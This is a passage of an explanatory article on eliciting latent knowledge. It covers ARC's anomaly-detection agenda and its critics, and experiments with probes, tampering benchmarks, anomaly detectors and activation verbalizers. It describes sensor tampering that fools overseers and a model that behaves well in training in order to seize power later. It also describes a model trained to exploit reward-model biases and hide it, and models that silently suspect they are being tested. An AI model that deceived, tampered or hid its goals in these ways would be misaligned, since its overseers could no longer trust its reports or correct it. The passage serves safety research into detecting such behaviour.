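π has to explain a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show consistent views of it, and it hardly changes over time. The predictor forecasts all this because training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds stay put, but that explanation doesn't help to tell one forecast from another. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation, which starts from the weights and the kind of scenes the predictor receives. The finished weights determine everything the predictor does, so it should be possible to explain its behaviour without referring to its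 training.

The explanation π depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic, with their persistence built in. A more complex one might track atoms and light, so that the diamond's persistence follows from the physics it models. In both cases π can use the predictor's own terms, so nobody has to work out which of its variables mean "diamond".

Suppose the predictor tracks atoms and light. In the trusted scenes, the picture stays the same from one frame to the next because the cameras pick up light reflected from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The forecast still shows a diamond, but only because the robber studied the original and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe, since a viewer would think so. The anomaly test should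 flag the plan, because π relied on the arrangement of atoms staying the same.

Tampering with the cameras also breaks the explanation, because they no longer record light from the diamond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that even replacing the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy would break it. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances can't push its atoms out of place, whereas the replacement is a very large disturbance that happens to end in the same structure. ARC thinks that if a robber could somehow keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly define that as not stealing it.

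ARC suggested trying the method on a small problem in the Game of Life. Two sensors on a 100-by-100 grid each report whether one cell is alive. They lie 50 cells apart along a diagonal, which a glider crosses in 200 steps. In every trusted run where the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, one glider has passed over both. In a new run, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing, so the usual explanation no longer holds even though the readings match. ARC expected ordinary training on labels to solve this version, so success would matter only if the method worked without labels.

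### Several reasons at once

A real predictor may forecast a diamond for many reasons, and the trusted scenes may contain a little tampering that nobody noticed. Alignment Research Center therefore proposed a cautious rule in which the overseer picks a number ε larger than the share of bad reasons in the trusted scenes. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those scenes is "plausibly good". If any plausibly good set fails to explain a new forecast, the overseer treats the plan as suspect.

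The table applies this rule to four reasons with invented shares. For simplicity, exactly one of them applies in each scene.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted scenes | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.15% | ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.7% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A dog scares a thief away | 0.2% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
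| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Accept | Reject | Reject |

With ε at 0.15%, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but nothing else, so the rule rejects exactly the right plans. A smaller ε would make tampering count as normal, while a larger one would make the rule reject harmless plans that rely on the dog as well. The rule also needs reasons that behave like terms in a sum, because if the overseer could include or exclude individual scenes at will, some plausibly good set would explain any forecast.

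ARC thought false alarms like the one about the dog would be mild and manageable. It worried more about good plans that work in a new way. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted scenes, a clever defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to look safe, so the test might reject the plans the owner wanted the AI for.

A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. In the trusted scenes, the camera and the plate both read normally because the diamond is there, and the same is true after a clever defence. If a robber tampers with both sensors, they still agree, but only because of the tampering. The overseer could therefore check whether the sensors agree because the diamond is there, and accept new ways of keeping it there. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until it knew more about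 what an explanation should be.

### Arguments that assume independence

ARC looks for a heuristic argument to serve as π and does not require a proof. If the predictor simulates physics in detail, nobody expects to prove from its weights that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there a second later. Heuristic arguments treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, a starting assumption ARC calls the presumption of independence.

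The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. An alarm goes off when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the alarm goes off with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples. Waiting for the alarm itself would take about 10¹⁸.

Now suppose someone finds in the weights that the first two conditions always hold together. The estimate becomes 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², a million times higher. A valid proof stays valid whatever else is discovered, but a heuristic argument can change whenever somebody finds structure that it missed. The explanation π has to supply that structure.

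ARC also wants the estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that an estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. For example, a network with 20-bit inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep predicting 0 for the untested inputs, so it would put the average at 100 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It would move to 1 only if π contained a reason why the other inputs should also give 1. This caution makes sense for a model that may behave well only when someone is testing it, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

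### Why the weights do not supply an explanation

With full access, the overseer can follow every multiplication that leads to a forecast and reproduce it, but this doesn't explain why the same pattern appears across millions of scenes. In *returning to arc*, Christiano gives the example of testing the language model GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can run the model and find that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works.

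The explanation that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, because an algorithm would use it. Not having to put the explanation in human terms removes one obstacle to interpreting networks, but somebody still has to find it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining explanations, finding them and checking whether they apply to a new case. ARC had some intuition for why defining and checking explanations should be possible, but none for finding them, and thought the plan was most likely to fail at that step.

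In the examples where the ideas for finding explanations failed, gradient descent probably couldn't have learned an honest reporter even from correct labels, so no other approach to ELK would have worked there either.

Most cryptographers also believe that people can build models with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would detect. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching the whole training run, which ELK allows, and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

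### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in 2025 in the post *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from simple logic gates and never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C takes and returns 3n bits, and has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

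For a circuit that shuffles its inputs at random, P would be an extraordinary accident. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output. The probability that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and roughly 1,024 of them should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have P, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the final zeros into ones.

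The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V that receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the size of its input), and satisfies two conditions:

- For every C that has P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V may accept some circuits that lack P. If a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern, the estimated chance that it has P is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept such circuits, because some of them have P and may have no other structure to point out. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, among other things, that whenever no input to a circuit produces a given result, there is a short proof that none does. ARC,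 like most complexity theorists, believes that NP and coNP are different.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't exclude a circuit that has P by luck, so the conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true. One of the ARC researchers wrote in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A simpler version about the number of triangles in a graph turned out to be true, but ARC found the reason uninteresting.

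The probability estimate also treats random reversible circuits as if they were random shufflings. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) still describes as wide open the conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are indistinguishable from random shufflings.

ARC says it believes in the whole plan at least partly because it believes the conjecture. But a proof would show only that a certain kind of advice exists for circuits with one particular property. The overseer would still have to find an explanation of a trained network using a practical amount of resources.

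### Doing as well as sampling

In 2025, ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as one can by running it on random inputs. Alignment Research Center calls the belief behind this work the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c specifies which question the estimator has to answer. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

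1. G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its error is no larger than the error of sampling, on average over random c:

   E_c [ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x M_θ(c, x))² ] ≤ ε² · E_c [ Var_x M_θ(c, x) ]

3. G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets roughly the time that 10,000 runs take and has to be as accurate as an average over 10,000 samples. The question c is needed because, if there were only one question, π could simply contain the answer.

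ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This would matter most for rare disasters, because if a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million samples will probably contain no example of it.

Another version of the principle requires that people can find the explanations, using an algorithm that runs alongside training and takes about as long. ARC calls doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but its 2021 definition of ELK allowed only a little extra computation.

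The most developed result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The algorithm takes the random weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running any inputs through it. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the activations, layer by layer, through to the output.

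For a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the algorithm provably beats sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, though the proof covers only polynomial activation functions. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

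The algorithm was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events with odds of about one in 570,000, with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would usually have found no such event.

Trained networks remain much harder to explain. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training gives the weights structure, and expect that a better method would need access to the training process. In the discussion of *returning to arc*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. One network in ARC's test collection has only 432 parameters.

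Estimating rare events would not by itself solve ELK. In ARC's current plan, a separate system judges whether each output is catastrophic, and the estimator calculates how often that system would classify an output as catastrophic. A more capable model might fool the judging system, as the thief fools the camera. Anomaly detection is meant to help with this problem, but an ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner", although some colleagues were still optimistic about it.

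### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. One of his objections to anomaly detection builds on ARC's own worry that a good plan may work in a new way. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of microscopic robots, which appear in none of the trusted scenes. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of the usual reason could include this defence and still exclude tampering. He suspected that even a new type of drill might set off a false alarm, while his colleagues expected trouble only in stranger cases. They couldn't settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

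Because tampering is fragile, ARC proposed that in such cases the overseer remove parts of a plan and see what the predictor forecasts. If half of an honest defence is missing, the thief may get the diamond, and the camera and the pressure plate will both show that it has gone. But if the plan relies on tampering and half of that is missing, the camera may show a diamond while the plate registers nothing, and this contradiction would expose the plan.

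Matolcsi thought this was clever but found several gaps. If the plan is to hire someone to tamper with the sensors, removing that step removes all the tampering, so no contradiction appears. An honest plan can also fail the test. Suppose the thief is attacking both sensors and the AI is defending them. If half the defence is missing, the thief takes over one sensor and the two disagree, so the overseer rejects a plan that would have worked. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

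Matolcsi raised a different problem about a model that behaves well in training only as a means of gaining power later. When it betrays its owner, it may be acting for its usual reason, since the same goal also explains its good behaviour. ARC had hoped to separate the two cases by what makes the outputs vary. In training, the answers would vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while in a betrayal they would vary with its strategy. Matolcsi did not see why the two cases had to differ in this way.

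Matolcsi's biggest fear was that explanations would be hard to find in the first place. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) points out that a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which no study of its weights could explain. An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it also takes "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it explains nothing that matters for safety. An explanation can also go too deep. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and a search that tried to rediscover Newton's theory could run out of compute before it reached any deception.

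In 2025, one ARC researcher replied that false alarms in anomaly detection were among the problems raised that worried him most. He first defended the more limited goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments about neural networks. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the question of brute facts.

In 2026, ARC gave a bolder reply. It now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, including facts such as how much a queen is worth in chess, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about data from the outside world. It would look for the simplest set of such unexplained facts from which the model's performance follows. This search should accept simple facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and avoid "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model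 itself. ARC also now wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that helps to answer typical questions about it, and no longer plans to divide a limited budget among separate questions.

This answers the worry about brute facts better than the one about the robot swarm. It makes the claim easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by calling some regularity inexplicable. But the overseer still needs a way to distinguish the diamond from everything else that makes the sensors agree. Christiano wants to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. In the discussion of *returning to arc*, he wrote that he had some thoughts about why this should work, but that they were far from complete.

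### ARC's two bets

In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

His 10% estimate is for ARC to succeed in time. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of a worst-case solution to ELK, with no deadline, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. These forecasts are about different things, so the drop to 10% doesn't measure how much confidence he has lost. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, using methods that work for models trained on real-world data. The resulting estimates would also have to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which he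 thought was much too high.

Christiano says the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that "all computational phenomena have good explanations", which he considers very likely. The second is that "it's tractable to find good explanations for neural network behavior", which he considers much riskier and puts below 50%. He hopes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it was. Mathematicians discover surprising patterns by hand and have generally managed to explain them by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can also find explanations for the behaviours it has found.

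He presents this work as a backup. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the bets are wrong, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

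## What experiments on language models have read from internals

ARC's work was mostly theoretical, but other researchers tried to read answers out of existing language models. They used questions whose answers they knew so that they could score the results and measure progress. Using such questions also makes a good score harder to interpret, because a human simulator that models a well-informed person may give the right answers too. Interpreting each result therefore requires knowing where the experiment got its true labels and whether a human simulator would have scored as well.

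Most of these experiments train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear, meaning it turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability.

### Searching for truth without labels

Using no labels avoids the mistakes humans make in labeling. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that a model's representation of truth must be consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features inside a network to be consistent in this way.

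Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

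loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe then averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to give "yes" a probability of 0.85.

This loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, so their evaluation used labels, though they also describe a way to choose without them.

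The probe was right 71.2% of the time across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tested the models with a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to contain answers that the model was no longer giving. However, correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA may have lost accuracy because the format was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating errors.

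People can answer the questions used, such as whether a film review was positive or which ending suited a short story, so a human simulator would have scored very well. Burns and colleagues did not present their method as a solution to ARC's problem. They noted that ELK is a worst-case theoretical problem, while theirs was an empirical one on which progress is possible with current models.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that consistency does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero.

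The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried to produce one by training. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them identified the added word every time.

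In a second test, each prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, Alice sorted texts by topic and answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. They did well on other topics, so a failure to learn the task does not explain these errors.

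Alice's opinion corresponds to the fooled viewer's belief in the vault example. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people and groups write. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so a stricter consistency test could still select somebody else's beliefs over the model's own knowledge. They caution that in the second test, a probe could have scored just as well by checking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

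A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer. The failures came only from the rule for choosing among possible readings of the activations.

### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether probes can recover an answer that a model knows but doesn't give. They made 96 models for the test by fine-tuning eight models on each of twelve sets of questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". For example, if a "Bob" prompt asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers according to whether the city is east of Greenwich, so it says yes for Sydney.

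The main test imitates the overseer's position. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, where people could trust the labels, and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. A probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's output from Alice's prompts, because the two are the same there, but they often differ in Bob's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true case above a random false one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

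| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels, tested on Bob's prompts (the floor) | 0.53 |
| Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's prompts (best method) | 0.79 |
| Trained on true labels, tested on Alice's prompts (the ceiling) | 0.87 |

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling when the test questions were no harder than the training ones, and 75% when they were harder.

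Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers matched the answer the model was about to output. An overseer can't use the answers to hard questions to pick the layer, so the researchers decided in advance to use the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on its training questions as the best layer's probe.

Contrast-consistent search did worse here, recovering 54% of the gap. It is attractive because it can also train on questions nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% when trained on Bob's hard questions as well. Its probes rarely reproduced Bob's answers, however, so favoring consistency may still be useful when combined with labels.

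If Bob is the fooled overseer, a reporter that simulated him would score near the floor, so this experiment can detect that kind of human simulator. It can't detect one that simulates somebody who knows geography and arithmetic, because people know the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues deliberately chose questions with known answers, since they could not have measured progress without a source of truth.

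Fine-tuning may also have made the truth easier to find. The models were trained to give correct answers under Alice's name, which favoured representing those answers in a form that was easy to use. The vault's predictor is trained only to forecast video, so nothing in its training rewards it for representing the answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" in a form a linear probe can read.

### A vault made of code

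Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test much closer to ARC's story. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether an event happened, but tampering can affect all of them at once.

In the first dataset, the vault is a list in a short computer program and starts out containing an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code. At the end, the program measures how shiny the vault's shiniest object is, how hard its hardest object is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

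In one harmless program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes it. In a program with tampering, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shininess and print the description. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look right. The true label depends on whether the Diamond object is still in the list.

The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they may not. The researchers hide the true labels for the untrusted programs. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the measurements are all positive and the diamond is present, while in another 10% they are all positive but the diamond is missing.

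A reporter that predicts only whether the measurements look right would be correct on 8,000 of those 10,000 programs, or 80%. To keep such a reporter from doing well, Roger and colleagues count only programs whose measurements are all positive, and measure how often the reporter gives a higher score to a program with a diamond than to one without. A reporter that only predicts the measurements then gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

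Of the experiments here, this one has the clearest counterpart to the viewer who trusts the camera. A simulation of that viewer fails the test, but a simulation of a programmer would pass, because a programmer can follow a few lines of code and see where the diamond went. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the best possible performance. Training on the hidden labels made the diamond task easy, so the model could detect the theft, and the difficulty was in eliciting that knowledge.

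Another dataset contains stories in which an AI has to make a certain profit and may fool its auditor. The language model GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome, because testing real companies would have cost too much. The labels are therefore GPT-4's judgments about fiction, and a reporter that simulated a careful reader could probably match many of them.

Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves and did not train an AI to find ways to tamper. Their results therefore don't show whether a method would work against a planner that searches for programs to fool it.

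### Flagging unusual activations

Mallen and colleagues also used the quirky models for an early test of anomaly detection. They recorded the scores that probes on every layer gave to Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far each new question's scores lay from the average, relative to how much scores on the easy questions varied. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over the datasets.

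The detector had seen no examples of Bob, but it could have succeeded just by recognising names, because every normal prompt contained one name and every abnormal prompt contained another. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob, and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted set. This made detection harder on nearly every task, often much harder.

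They then tried many kinds of detector on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some measured activations directly, while others measured how much the answer would change if the researchers altered parts of the computation. For four of the tasks, the table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the best detector's AUROC.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
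|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Does a city have over 30,000 people? | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The "best" figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an overseer with no labelled anomalies couldn't know which detector to choose. Using several at once would not help much, since most detectors based on activations made nearly the same distinctions.

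Some of the failures came from the model or the data rather than the detectors. On a few tasks, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. In the task about city size, the easy cities were large and the hard ones small, so the correct answer was almost always "yes" for easy cities and "no" for hard ones, whoever was answering. On reviews, though, Llama did learn Bob's behaviour, and the detectors still did badly.

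The detectors separated Bob from Alice about as well when the two gave the same answer as when they disagreed. ARC would want this in principle, since a diamond can look safe for the wrong reason. But a detector that picked up some remaining trace of the names would produce the same result. The researchers labelled a case anomalous if it had a Bob-like name, so the scores can't be used to tell which happened.

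These detectors measure statistical distance and don't provide the kind of mechanistic explanation that ARC hoped to find. Their failures are therefore little evidence about whether ARC's proposal would work, but they show that an easier substitute can fail even on simple tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and tests.

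### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A probe can be used to answer only one question about a model's activations. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe in words another model's activations, or to answer questions about them, so it is closer to the reporter in ARC's thought experiment.

In 2025, Anthropic described a kind of verbalizer called an activation oracle. It usually starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers run the target on some text, record its activations and add them to the oracle's own activations at reserved places in a prompt. They then ask the oracle a question and train it towards the right answer, using three kinds of data:

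- In some conversations, the target has an instruction such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about how the target will behave. Another model, which can read the instruction, writes the correct answers.
- Seven existing datasets supply yes-or-no questions, for instance about whether a text is positive.
- The oracle has to reproduce the text that came just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations. Nobody needs to label this data, so there can be a great deal of it.

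Most of the tests came from earlier work on models with secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in which a "Taboo" model gives clues to a secret word but never states it. The model has to infer the word, because its training data doesn't contain it either. Both interpretability methods and methods that use only the model's answers recovered the word.

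Anthropic's researchers took activations from the point where the Taboo model begins its reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" On three of four tests of this general kind, the oracle matched or beat the best earlier method. Clever prompting alone did better on the fourth.

The experimenters knew the secrets because they had planted them. The oracle read the Taboo model's activations before the model's reply contained any clues. This matters because a person who read enough clues could often guess the word, so a human simulator with access to them might also do well. The oracle had also been trained only on the original model, from before fine-tuning introduced the secret, so it can't have learned the word in advance. This is fairly good evidence that it read something from the activations.

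Anthropic warned that an oracle may be capable enough to infer things the target has not, and report them as the target's beliefs. For example, if the target has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish, the oracle could draw that conclusion and attribute it to the target. A later Anthropic study trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by ten percentage points in either direction. When asked about an evasive answer on electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

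### Whose knowledge is in the description?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether verbalizers reveal anything about the target model that isn't already in the target model's input. They studied two earlier methods, Latent Interpretation Tuning, which trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training.

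A common test gives the target a text about, say, the United States and asks the verbalizer for the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same text and question to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. With Llama, the copy and the trained verbalizer were both right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral, the copy was right 68% of the time and the verbalizer 61%. Because a model can pass this test without access to the target's internals, passing it isn't evidence that the verbalizer has read them.

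The researchers also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. A second model, given only the recovered text, answered the questions about as well as the trained verbalizer on most tasks. A verbalizer could likewise be working out what the target had read and then answering from general knowledge, without its answers revealing this.

To test whether the answers came from the target or from the verbalizer's own knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, the facts fitted the stereotypes that go with each name, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. In the third, the people and facts were fantasy, and accuracy was zero on every question. The target had learned the facts in all three versions,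 but the verbalizer was usually right only when it could have guessed the answer from the person's name.

They then did the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful description should not have contained the facts, yet the trained verbalizer gave the "right" answer on 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the topic. A few of these could be lucky guesses, because each topic had at most ten possible answers. The scores were much the same in a test where both models knew the facts.

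These results come from models with about eight billion parameters and older verbalizers. A linear probe trained on the fantasy facts did only about as well as the verbalizers, so the activations may not have held those facts in an accessible form. Still, running a copy of the describer without activations as a control takes little compute, and without that control a high score is weak evidence that the describer read anything from the activations.

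### Descriptions that have to restore the activation

Anthropic's next kind of verbalizer needs no questions or correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a paragraph of text. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to restore the activation. Both learn to make the difference small:

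loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

If the two models start untrained, the text soon becomes gibberish. So both are first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstruction accounts for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Joint training raises this to 60–80%.

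The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, but they proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer described its activations as containing the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies, which independently confirmed the explanation.

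The hardest test used a model trained to have a hidden goal. Anthropic first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with the verbalizer succeeded in some runs without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done.

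In this test, the experimenters planted a truth that an ordinary reader would miss. Someone who saw the recipes might notice the chocolate but would have no reason to think of reward models, so a simulator of that reader would fail the test.

The control that Li and colleagues recommend matters here too, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model and so already had the Oxford study in its weights. It might have produced the phrase "reward model bias" from those weights rather than from the activations it was given. However, verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so the descriptions did depend on which activations went in. The source may not matter to an auditor, since either one would reveal what the training had taught, but it matters for ELK because the overseer needs to know what the predictor has inferred about one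 particular scene.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so, a question for which there are no true labels. They took descriptions at 50 points in each response and counted the response if any of them mentioned a test. The rate was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%.

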